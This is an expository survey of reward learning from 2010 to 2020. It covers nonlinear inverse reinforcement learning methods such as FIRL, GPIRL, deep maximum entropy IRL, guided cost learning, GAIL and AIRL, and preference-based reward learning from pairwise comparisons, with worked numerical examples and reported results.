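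The model can't reproduce such a change of mind because it has one fixed weight per road type. Ziebart and colleagues planned to add features for time of day and weather, and others specific enough to explain why drivers avoid a steep road in winter. For the same reason as on the wet road, the model would need the product of steepness and winter as a feature, not just a separate feature for each.

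## Inverse reinforcement learning with nonlinear rewards, 2010–2018

Adding a feature such as "steep × winter" to a route model is easy once somebody has thought of it. Between 2010 and 2018, researchers tried to automate the search for such features. Early methods combined simple features into more useful ones. Later methods represented the reward with Gaussian processes and neural networks, which can express far more than a weighted sum. Each method dropped at least one of the usual assumptions, but required more data or computation or introduced a new restriction. All kept the assumption that reward adds up over time.

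### Building features from simpler ones

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, an algorithm that builds its own features. The designer supplies a large collection of simple "component" features, such as yes-or-no tests on the state, and FIRL joins the relevant ones into logical conjunctions. For example, the value of the conjunction "fast and wet" is the product fast × wet. The reward is still linear, but in the constructed features rather than the component ones.

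Trying every conjunction is impractical because 128 tests form 8,128 possible pairs and 341,376 possible triples. Levine and colleagues' algorithm instead alternates between two steps. It first solves a quadratic program to find rewards for all states that make the demonstrations optimal and stay close to what the current features can express. It then fits a regression tree, which splits the states by the component tests until the states in each branch have similar rewards. The conjunction of tests along each branch becomes a feature for the next round.

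They tried FIRL on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. One of the two driving styles, "lawful", meant driving fast but not speeding in the right lane. These are the results for that style, on a scale where the slowest speed is 1:

| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
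| Boosted maximum margin planning, starting from one relevant feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Boosted maximum margin planning | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |

Maximum margin planning mispredicts the expert's actions only about four percentage points more often than FIRL, yet its car soon slows to speed 1 and stays there. The boosted version also builds extra features, but it cannot discard irrelevant ones, and on this road it does no better than the linear original. When Levine and colleagues started it from a single feature they knew was relevant, it matched the expert's average speed to three decimal places. But in the videos it sometimes speeds in the right lane, which is the one thing the expert avoids.

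FIRL doesn't need to be given the right features, only the components to build them from, but it assumes that experts are perfect. Its quadratic program has to make the demonstrations optimal, so if the driver makes mistakes, FIRL builds features under which those mistakes are optimal. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Choi and Kim also learned a reward that is linear in conjunctions, but used a Bayesian model to find the conjunctions.

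### A Gaussian process and its relevance weights

In 2011 Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, kept the designer's features and dropped the weighted sum. They treated the reward as an unknown function of the features and put a Gaussian process over it. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a "kernel" says how strongly the values at two points go together. Their basic kernel is

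k(s, s′) = v · exp(−½ Σ λᵢ (φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′))²)

where v is the overall variance and each feature i has a relevance weight λᵢ, which is zero or positive.

If two states have the same features, the exponential is 1 and their rewards must be equal. As the features move apart, the exponential shrinks and the two rewards become less correlated. The relevance weights set how fast this happens for each feature.

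Suppose the program has estimated a reward of −5 for driving fast on a wet road and has no other information. Its estimate for driving fast on a dry road is then −5 × exp(−½λ), where λ is the relevance weight of "wet". With λ = 0 the estimate is −5, because wetness has no effect on it. With λ = 4 the estimate is −0.68, close to the neutral value of zero, and demonstrations on dry roads can then raise it to +1. If the radio doesn't affect the reward, its relevance weight can fall to zero, and rewards learned with the radio on also apply with it off.

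Unlike a weight in a linear reward, a relevance weight has no sign and does not specify how much of one feature to trade for another. "Fast" can have a high relevance weight because speed is good in one place and very bad in another.

GPIRL isn't given the rewards, so it has to infer them together with the relevance weights. It searches for values that make the demonstrations likely under the maximum entropy model and also score well under the Gaussian process, which favours simple functions. A further penalty pushes the relevance weights towards zero. With these terms alone, all the rewards can shrink to zero, followed by all the relevance weights, and the score then grows without limit. Levine and colleagues added a prior to prevent this.

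### Where the Gaussian process did better

They tested the method on Objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects. A cell has positive reward if it is within three cells of colour 1 and two cells of colour 2, negative reward if it is within three cells of colour 1 but not within two cells of colour 2, and zero reward otherwise. The features are either the distances to the nearest object of each colour or yes-or-no tests on those distances. Most of the colours don't affect the reward.

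Suppose the reward is +1 near both colours, −1 near colour 1 alone and 0 near colour 2 alone. A weighted sum of "near colour 1" and "near colour 2" can't express this. To match the first two rewards, the weights have to be −1 and +2. Cells near colour 2 alone then get +2, so an agent trained on this sum would prefer them to cells near both colours.

Levine and colleagues measured how much true reward a learner loses by following the reward it inferred. With 16 or more short demonstrations on a 32 by 32 grid, GPIRL lost almost none, even on new grids where the objects were in different places. The linear maximum entropy method improved with more demonstrations but still lost more than GPIRL. FIRL also lost more than GPIRL, probably because the demonstrations contained mistakes.

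Their other test used a driver who goes as fast as possible but slows down near police vehicles, so speed interacts with police presence just as it does with rain. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the older methods on the road where it had learned, but much better on new roads. Apparently, a learner can reproduce the behaviour on one road with a reward that uses the wrong features, and the mistake shows only on a different road. The results were similar when people drove the simulator themselves.

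Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the tests favor their method. They chose tasks that are hard for methods that assume a linear reward, and they expect the linear maximum entropy method to do about as well when the reward is linear in the available features.

GPIRL takes more computation. At every step it inverts a matrix with one row per reference point (called an "inducing point"), and the work grows with the cube of the number of points. Using all 1,024 cells of a 32 by 32 grid takes about 512 times as much work as using 128 of them, so the program uses a subset, mostly states that the demonstrations visited. The objective also has several peaks, and Levine and colleagues needed random restarts to find a good peak with one of their kernels.

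### Passing the difference in visits through a network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network and kept almost everything else in the maximum entropy method. The change is small because the original gradient is a product of two factors, only one of which depends on the form of the reward function.

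Let m(s) be the average number of times a demonstration visits state s, and treat the reward of each state as a separate number r(s). The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L = Σ m(s) · r(s) − log Z

The derivative of the first term with respect to r(s) is m(s). The derivative of log Z is the number of visits the model expects, which we can call m̂(s), because Z adds up the exponentials of whole trajectories and each visit to s contributes one r(s) to the exponent. So

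∂L/∂r(s) = m(s) − m̂(s)

If people visit a state more often than the model expects, its reward should rise. In a network with parameters θ, nobody can move r(s) directly, and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = Σ (m(s) − m̂(s)) · ∂r(s)/∂θ

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, computes the second factor. It sends the difference in visits back from the output as the error signal. For a linear reward, ∂r(s)/∂w is φ(s), and the formula reduces to the one from 2008, the difference in feature totals.

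The example of the driver on the wet road shows the advantage of using a network. Half the days are wet, and the driver chooses a speed each day as before. The untrained model assigns equal probability to all four combinations of road condition and speed.

| | Driver's share of days | Model's share | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, dry | 36.6% | 25% | +11.6 |
| Slow, dry | 13.4% | 25% | −11.6 |
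| Fast, wet | 0.3% | 25% | −24.7 |
| Slow, wet | 49.7% | 25% | +24.7 |

A linear learner with the features "fast" and "wet" adds the two "fast" rows together. Its weight on "fast" gets a signal of 11.6 − 24.7 = −13.1 points, so the wet days outweigh the evidence that the driver likes speed on dry roads. If the network has a hidden unit that computes max(0, fast + wet − 1), which is 1 only when both features are present, that unit's weight gets the full −24.7 points. With more training, the weight on "fast" settles at +1 and the hidden unit's weight at −6, which is the true reward. A real network's hidden units compute nothing useful at first, but the same signal also adjusts the weights inside them.

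Training is no longer guaranteed to reach the best parameters, and the network does not make planning easier. In every round, the program still has to use known transition probabilities to compute a policy for the current rewards and then the expected state visits, which is practical on a grid but not for a robot arm.

### Linear, Gaussian-process and neural rewards on the same grids

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the three on Objectworld and on Binaryworld, a harder grid they designed. Each Binaryworld cell is randomly blue or red, and its features are the nine colours in the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

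In Binaryworld, the colour of any single cell is a weak predictor of reward. If blue and red are equally common, the weighted sum with the smallest squared error gives every blue cell the same slightly negative weight and explains about 5% of the variation in reward. The neighbourhood it scores highest has no blue cells, and its true reward is zero. A Gaussian process can represent the true reward in principle, but its kernel builds in the assumption that similar features have similar rewards, and changing one cell's colour can turn the best neighbourhood into the worst. Relevance weights don't help, since all nine cells matter equally.

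Wulfmeier and colleagues report the comparison in plots, which come to this:

| | Linear maximum entropy | Gaussian process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectworld, few demonstrations | Misses the nonlinear structure | Good | Behind the Gaussian process |
| Objectworld, more demonstrations | Still misses it | Good | About as good as the Gaussian process |
| Objectworld, more irrelevant colours | No result described | Robust | Robust, with slightly more overfitting |
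| Binaryworld | Cannot express the reward | Needs many more demonstrations | Recovers the reward accurately |

Choi and Kim's method also did poorly on Binaryworld. To describe this reward with conjunctions takes one for each of the 512 possible neighbourhoods.

The Gaussian process thus learns from less data than the network when the reward is smooth, as it assumes, but does worse when the reward is not. The researchers wrote the rewards for both grids, and the demonstrations came from a simulated expert with 30% random actions. The experiments show that a network can recover an interaction between features that it was not given, but they do not show how often people's preferences resemble the reward in Binaryworld.

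In all of these comparisons, the network takes the same precomputed features as the other methods, one state at a time. It drops the weighted sum, but a designer still supplies the features, as in 2004. Only a separate convolutional version does without them. Its input is the raw map, which records only what is in each cell, so filters covering 3 by 3 blocks of cells must extract any information about the surroundings. This version needed more demonstrations, and its accuracy approached that of the version with precomputed features as the number of demonstrations grew. It couldn't have done better, because the designer's features on these grids are exactly the ones that define the reward. It also works only where states lie on a regular grid.

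### Estimating the normalising constant for a robot

A robot arm has continuous joint angles, and nobody can hand the learner exact transition probabilities for a gripper touching a plate. The sum over all trajectories, Z, is then out of reach. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated it by sampling. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, but the idea is the same for rewards:

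Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(ξⱼ)) ÷ q(ξⱼ)

Here the M trajectories come from a distribution q, and dividing by q corrects for having sampled some of them more often than others.

The choice of q strongly affects the accuracy of the estimate of Z. With 1,000 possible trajectories, ten with reward 5 and the rest with reward 0, Z is about 2,474. If twenty trajectories are drawn uniformly at random, there is an 82% chance that none of them has reward 5, in which case the estimate is 1,000. If q is instead proportional to exp(R), then exp(R) ÷ q equals Z for every trajectory, so a single sample gives the exact answer.

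Drawing samples that way requires a policy that is already good at the current reward. Guided cost learning therefore improves the two together:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and add the trajectories to a pool.
2. Use the pool and the demonstrations to update the reward network.
3. Improve the policy a little under the new reward, and repeat.

This method updates the reward after each small improvement in the policy, whereas older methods solved the whole planning problem before each small change to the reward. It also needs no model of the robot's surroundings.

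Without designed features, the network can fit a few dozen demonstrations in too many ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages abrupt changes in the cost along a trajectory. The other requires the cost to keep falling during a demonstration, because in tasks like putting a plate in a rack, a person usually gets steadily closer to the goal. Earlier researchers would have encoded this knowledge of the task in a feature.

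They taught a PR2 robot to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds into a cup, using 25 to 30 demonstrations in which a person moved the arm by hand. A cost function they wrote by hand for the dish task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. They compared their method with relative entropy IRL, an earlier sampling method that doesn't adapt its sampling distribution q.

| Task and form of the cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained along with the cost | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished cost |
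|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | – |

The affine row is the best evidence in this group of papers that a simple reward can fail on a real task. Its cost is the squared length of an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) of the inputs, so it includes squares of the inputs and products of pairs of them. The cost is linear in these terms and has more interactions than most designers would write by hand, yet no pour succeeded with it. This is only one task, though, and a designer with a good feature for the tilt of the cup might have made the cost work.

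The last column matters more to anyone who wants the reward itself. On the pouring task, a policy trained from scratch on the finished cost succeeded only 34% of the time. Finn and colleagues explain that the cost tends to be right only near the trajectories it was trained on, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost. That is reasonable if the goal is only to complete the pouring task, but it gives up the main argument for IRL over copying demonstrations, that a reward can be reused when circumstances change.

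The network's inputs still included some features, such as the gripper's position relative to a target and, for pouring, visual features that a separate network had learned from camera images. Finn and colleagues also tried using raw pixels, but this failed because too many cost functions fitted the demonstrations. The networks were small and the demonstrations few, so this failure is weak evidence of what a large modern network could do.

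### Giving up the reward

If only the policy is needed, learning a reward may be an unnecessary step. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) call learning a policy through IRL indirect and possibly slow. Their method, GAIL, extracts a policy directly.

*RAIL* (2017), a paper on making GAIL risk-averse, describes the underlying problem as a contest between a reward and a policy. The reward is chosen to make the expert outperform the policy by as much as possible, and the policy is chosen to keep that largest gap small while staying as random as possible. Abbeel and Ng's loop did something similar with weights on given features. GAIL replaces the weights with a neural network, called a discriminator, that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner rather than the expert. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate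 and changing the policy so that its behavior is harder to distinguish from the expert's.

Nobody has to supply features, since the discriminator can detect any difference in behaviour. Ho and Ermon report large gains over earlier imitation methods that work without a model of the environment. However, the learner has to keep acting in the environment throughout training, and the method doesn't produce a reward that can be reused.

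If the learner produces a state and action with probability p and the expert produces them with probability e, the best possible discriminator outputs p ÷ (p + e). Once the learner has matched the expert, p equals e and the output is ½ everywhere. A reward computed from this output is the same for every state and action, so it is as useless as the zero reward that troubled Ng and Russell.

### A discriminator with a reward inside

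Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the contest and changed the form of the discriminator so that a reward survives. In their method, AIRL, the probability that a state and action came from the expert is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) ÷ (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

where f is a neural network and π(a | s) is the known probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The policy's reward for fooling it is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). This is f plus a bonus for randomness.

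The discriminator still ends up at ½ everywhere, but now this means exp(f(s, a)) = π(a | s), so f holds the information. An earlier proposal applied the same formula to whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues implemented it and found that it failed on all but the simplest of four tasks, because a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories overfits and gives the policy little to learn from.

f is a poor reward too. Suppose an expert in a maze goes left at a junction 90% of the time. Then f is log 0.9 = −0.11 for left and log 0.1 = −2.30 for right. If the wall is moved so that it blocks the left path, f is still higher for going left, because it is based on what the expert did in the original maze, which depended on both the goal and the layout.

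To separate them, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms are a form of reward shaping, which adds reward for moving towards promising states without changing the best policy. The reward to keep is g. It provably recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the outcome of each action is certain, and the states are sufficiently connected with one another.

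The neural network reward still assumes that reward depends only on the current state. It can represent a driver's preference about speed, which is part of the state, but not a passenger's dislike of hard braking unless the state also includes acceleration.

On small random problems with 16 states, the state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward. A version whose reward could also depend on the action learned a mixture like f, and its policy was barely better than random when the transition probabilities changed. In a maze whose wall moved between training and testing, state-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently.

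The hardest transfer test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank its two front legs, then trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. GAIL's policy, copied over unchanged, scored −58.8 and didn't move the ant forward. The learned reward was good enough to produce a new gait, but the resulting score was less than half the 315.5 reached by training on the true reward.

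AIRL's learned reward gave it no advantage over GAIL when nothing changed between training and testing. With 50 demonstrations on each of four standard tasks, unrestricted AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. On Half-Cheetah, a running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8, GAIL 1,642.8 and the expert 1,811.2. The version of AIRL whose reward depends only on the state scored 891.9. This restriction makes the reward transferable, but it can evidently also worsen performance on the original task. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tried to avoid this trade-off by learning a transferable reward that also depends on the action, with a shaping term based on how much control the agent has over what happens next.

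All the demonstrations in these AIRL experiments came from policies that Fu and colleagues had trained on the true reward. People make stranger mistakes than these policies do, and their reasons for acting may depend on things that are not in the simulator.

### Choosing readable features automatically

A person could read a driver's 15 reward weights from 2004 in a minute and change any they disliked. This isn't possible with the thousands of parameters in a reward network. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) criticizes adversarial methods for this problem, and instead automatically selects a small set of relevant state features and builds a compact reward from them. It reports success on several simulated control tasks with many continuous state variables.

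This is close to the 2010 plan, with a program choosing the features and a person able to inspect the result. The result still depends on which candidate features the program can choose from. Powers and products of the state variables are an obvious choice, because matching their averages makes the learner reproduce the means, variances and correlations in the demonstrations. However, the number of these terms grows quickly with their degree. With 20 state variables, there are 210 squares and pairwise products, and 1,540 terms of degree three.

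Some newer work, including the 2026 paper on robust optimisation against reward hacking, still uses rewards that are weighted sums of given features. This is consistent with the experiments from 2011 to 2018, in which nonlinear rewards performed better when the task depended on an interaction that the given features lacked. Levine and colleagues never expected them to perform better when a designer had already included that interaction in the features.

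## Learning from pairwise comparisons, 2011–2020

Learning from demonstrations requires somebody who can perform the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but may not be able to demonstrate it. For example, nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts was better.

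Demonstrations can mislead even when they are easy to give. Sadigh (2017) points out in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* that people may not drive the way they would like to. Ordinary driving data also rarely include some of the situations that matter most, such as a choice between two bad outcomes. A program can generate such a situation for a person to judge.

Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare behaviours consistently much more easily than they could give them consistent numerical scores. But an answer to "A or B?" carries at most one bit of information, so ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 candidate rewards. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) consider comparisons alone very inefficient, and use demonstrations to give the learner a starting point.

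### What one answer says about the weights

The Bradley–Terry model turns two rewards into the probability of an answer. With β = 1, the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) ÷ (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win.

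Suppose a car's reward has two features, the distance covered in hundreds of metres and the number of near misses, with weights w = (1, −2). Trajectory A covers 300 metres with one near miss, so its features are (3, 1) and its reward is 3 − 2 = 1. Trajectory B covers 200 metres with none, so its features are (2, 0) and its reward is 2. The model predicts that the person prefers B with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73.

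To learn the weights, a program minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up −log P(the answer given) over all the comparisons. If the person chooses B, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chooses A, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31. The direction that reduces the loss fastest is

(1 − P(the answer given)) × (features of the chosen trajectory − features of the other)

For the answer B this is 0.27 × (−1, −1), so both weights fall, making distance a little less valuable and near misses a little worse. For the answer A it would be 0.73 × (1, 1), a step almost three times as large, because the model gave that answer a probability of only 0.27.

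### Cutting the space of weights

If the person never makes mistakes, the answer B means that w·(features of B − features of A) > 0. In the example, this is −w₁ − w₂ > 0, or w₁ + w₂ < 0. The boundary w₁ + w₂ = 0 is a straight line through the origin, and the answer eliminates every weight vector on one side of it. With more features, the boundary is a plane or hyperplane, and the remaining weight vectors form a half-space.

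The scale of the weights does not affect an error-free answer, so with two features a learner only has to find a direction on a circle. If distance is already known to be good and near misses bad, the direction lies within a quarter of the circle, or 90 degrees. Comparing A with B tests whether avoiding a near miss is worth giving up 100 metres, and either answer leaves 45 degrees. If the answer is yes, the next question should be about 241 metres, which splits those 45 degrees in half. Ten well-chosen questions reduce 90 degrees to less than a tenth of a degree. Asking whether avoiding a near miss is worth one metre would waste a question, because the obvious answer eliminates only 0.6% of the quarter circle.

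Linearity makes this work in two ways. A trajectory of any length reduces to one vector of feature totals, so a question reduces to the difference between two vectors. And because every cut is flat, the surviving region is always convex. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, each answer lowers the probability of the weights on the wrong side instead of eliminating them. The logarithm of the posterior is then still concave, at least with a simple prior such as a uniform one, so the posterior has a single peak and standard algorithms can sample from it efficiently. A neural network offers no such guarantee, because the set of parameters that agree with an answer can have a curved boundary or fall into separate pieces. (In 2026, researchers returned to this kind of cut to fit the weights of named criteria.)

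The cuts can contradict each other if a feature is missing. When the driver who likes speed on dry roads and hates it on wet ones compares fast with slow in the same weather, an error-free answer about a dry road implies that the weight on "fast" is positive, and one about a wet road implies that it is negative. No weight satisfies both. The Bradley–Terry model treats the contradiction as error, and if half the questions are about wet roads, the fitted weight is −0.54, as it was for demonstrations. The weight now depends on which questions the program asked rather than on the climate.

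### Early experiments with hand-coded features

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag proposed learning behaviour from preferences in 2011. In their next paper, *APRIL* (2012), the program chose its own questions. According to Christiano and colleagues, who followed the same basic approach, Akrour's group assumed that reward was linear in the expectations of hand-coded features. The group studied small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and asked people to compare whole trajectories.

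Christiano and colleagues also describe a 2012 method by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli that scored behaviour by its distance from an unknown target policy, which was a linear function of hand-coded features. Wilson and colleagues generated the "human" answers from the same model that the learner assumed, so their experiments could not show whether real people answer that way.

### Designing a question for a driver

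In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), the program constructs its questions from scratch. Each question starts with a scenario that fixes the initial positions of two simulated cars, the person's and another, and everything the other car will do. The person sees two ways their own car could drive in that scenario and picks the one they prefer.

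The reward is a weighted sum of five features, which Sadigh's thesis describes:

- closeness to the edges of the road
- position relative to the lane
- the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit
- how well the car's heading matches the direction of the road
- closeness to the other car, measured by a bell-shaped curve that is longer along that car's heading

As with fast × wet, the designer has to build the nonlinearity into the features. A reward linear in raw speed would be greatest at either the highest or the lowest possible speed, whereas one that uses the squared difference between the speed and the speed limit can be greatest at the limit. The program learns only how much this feature matters compared with the other four.

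The program represents its uncertainty by a collection of sampled weight vectors, spread evenly over a ball at the start. For a possible question, let d be the difference between the two trajectories' feature totals. An answer multiplies the probability of each w by

min(1, exp(I × w·d))

where I is +1 if the person picks the first trajectory and −1 if they pick the second. Weights that agree with the answer keep their probability, and the others lose more of it the more strongly they disagree. The program looks for the question that maximises the volume removed by the less informative of the two answers.

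Here is how that works with only two sampled weight vectors:

| Values of w·d for the two samples | Average removed if the first trajectory wins | Average removed if the second wins | Guaranteed removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and +3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| +3 and −3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The program therefore favours questions for which some plausible weights strongly predict one answer and others strongly predict the other. It can't choose d freely, because both trajectories have to obey the physics of a car. But the average over samples is a smooth enough function of d, and d depends smoothly on the starting state and the steering and acceleration at each step, so the program can use the gradient to adjust these controls. After each answer it updates the probabilities, draws new samples and designs another question.

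Sadigh proves that this greedy approach, if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible strategy, removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that strategy would remove. For example, it needs about 60 questions to guarantee removing 95% of the volume that the best strategy would remove in 20. The proof ignores sampling errors and assumes that the program always finds the best question, although the search can get stuck at a worse one.

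A more serious weakness is that the guarantee applies to an update that uses the Bradley–Terry probability itself, and under that update the best question compares a trajectory with an identical copy. Each answer has a probability of ½ whatever the weights are, so either answer halves the probability of every possible set of weights. This removes half the volume, the most that a question can guarantee, but gives no information about which weights are right. The simpler update in the table avoids the problem because it removes nothing when d = 0, although Sadigh adopted it to make sampling faster. Maximising expected information gain also avoids it, since the gain is zero for identical trajectories. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) write in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that earlier work had already shown this approach to be useful.

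### Simulated drivers and real ones

In the simulations, an ideal user answered every question according to a hidden set of weights on the same five features. Sadigh measured the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true ones. This average starts at 0 and reaches 1 when all the samples point in the same direction as the true weights. After 200 questions, the distribution of sampled weights had converged close to the true weights.

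The new method, which designs its questions from scratch, learned significantly faster than two others. One picked scenarios at random and showed the best trajectories for two weight vectors drawn from the current distribution. The other picked the most informative question from a fixed set. When the methods could choose feature differences directly, without finding trajectories that produced them, choosing questions actively still helped, but designing them from scratch no longer did. So the benefit of designing questions seems to come from the difficulty of finding good trajectories for a moving car.

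The human study was much shorter, with ten questions per participant, and the program started from a reference distribution of weights instead of a uniform one. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate driving produced by the learned weights, slightly altered weights and heavily altered weights. They preferred the learned weights, but most ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that people could use the method to personalise a car. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator. The common starting point may also have contributed, since ten answers can't move a distribution over five weights very far unless the answers are very informative.

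The thesis also uses comparisons to estimate how wrong a learned linear reward is. If the learned reward scores trajectory B 0.3 higher than trajectory A but the person prefers A, the reward's errors on the two trajectories must differ by more than 0.3. From 100 comparisons, Sadigh chose an error bound of 0.1 for a model of a human driver. She then searched for the most dangerous actions the driver could take within that bound while sharing the road with an autonomous car. The cars didn't collide during a lane change, where a collision required an error of 0.11, but they did at an intersection, where 0.025 was enough. So a linear reward can be close to a person's true reward but still too inaccurate for safe planning.

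### A curve in place of the weights

Suppose a passenger prefers driving at 100 km/h to driving at either 80 or 120. A reward that is linear in speed cannot fit both preferences, whatever weight speed is given. One remedy is to let the reward switch between modes, each with its own set of weights. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) does this with five driving features. The reward is still linear within each mode, so it can fit both of this passenger's preferences only if the mode changes between questions.

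Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, instead modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, as Levine's group had done for demonstrations. This model can learn a reward that peaks at 100 km/h. Others had already fitted Gaussian processes to comparisons, but Bıyık and colleagues note that several of those methods did not include a step for selecting which comparisons to ask about. They tested their method on a robot playing mini-golf, where hitting the ball harder is better only up to a point.

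The answer "A over B" still means that r(A) − r(B) > 0, which is a flat cut through the space of possible rewards, but that space now has one dimension for each trajectory the person has seen. With a fixed kernel, the posterior over these rewards still has a single peak. However, the space grows as the person compares new trajectories, while the number of weights in a linear reward stays fixed. As with demonstrations, the method also needs features chosen so that trajectories with similar feature values have similar rewards.

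A Gaussian process that takes the features of a whole trajectory as input also doesn't require reward to add up over time. It could learn, for instance, that a second near miss matters much more than the first. The designer still supplies the features. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) later learned additional features from the comparisons themselves in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*.

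### Short clips and a neural network

Christiano and colleagues used a neural network to represent the whole reward function. In their robotics tasks, the network takes the simulator's description of the robot as input. In Atari games, it takes the last four frames of the screen, so nobody has to design features for the games. The method still assumes that reward adds up over time, because it scores a clip by summing the network's outputs along it.

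Three processes run at once:

1. A policy acts in the environment and learns by reinforcement learning to collect the predicted reward.
2. The program cuts short clips from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs.
3. The reward network trains on all the answers so far, with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The clips last one or two seconds. If the person calls two clips equally good, the loss counts the answer as half a vote for each. If the person can't compare them, the program discards the pair.

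The model also assumes that a person answers at random 10% of the time. In the near-miss example, this changes the probability of choosing B from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71, which hardly matters. It matters a great deal when somebody clicks the wrong button. If the predicted rewards differ by 20, the ordinary loss for a wrong click is also about 20, and the network may distort its rewards to explain it. With the 10% allowance, the loss can't exceed −log 0.05, or 3. This handles careless mistakes but not consistent ones. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, warns that ignoring the type of a teacher's irrationality could lead to poor inferences. (Later researchers also questioned whether people judge clips by total reward at all, and proposed regret instead.)

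A network with thousands of parameters has no convenient region to cut in half, so the program trains an ensemble of networks, usually three, each on a different random sample of the answers. It considers ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows the person those on which the networks disagree most. A pair is worth asking about if the networks give the first clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being preferred, but probably not if they give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

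### How far a few thousand answers went

The researchers first used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the learner and used to measure its performance. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips, averaging three to five seconds per comparison. In other runs, a program made the comparisons, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward.

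On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from the program, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because the network rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success, which made learning easier. For teaching a four-legged "ant" to run, human answers worked much better than the program's, apparently because people had been told to prefer an upright robot.

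The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each, were more mixed:

| Game | Result compared with reinforcement learning on the true score |
|---|---|
| Beam Rider, Pong | The program's answers matched it or came close, even with 3,300 of them |
| Seaquest | The program's answers came near it eventually, but learning was slower |
| Qbert | The same with the program's answers; with human answers the agent never beat the first level |
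| Space Invaders, Breakout | The program's answers never matched it, though the agent improved a lot |
| Enduro | Human answers did better than it |

On most games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on the program's answers, or slightly worse. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that explores at random seldom passes a car, so it seldom sees any reward. The contractors rewarded progress towards passing cars, which gave the agent something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert were too confusing to judge. Each robotics result from human answers comes from a single run, so small differences on those tasks mean little.

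The method also learned behaviour for which nobody had a reward function, using comparisons the researchers made themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300, although changes in the background disrupted this.

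These experiments show that learning a reward from comparisons is affordable. Five thousand answers took about five hours of work, which would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Reward models for language models later used the same loss.

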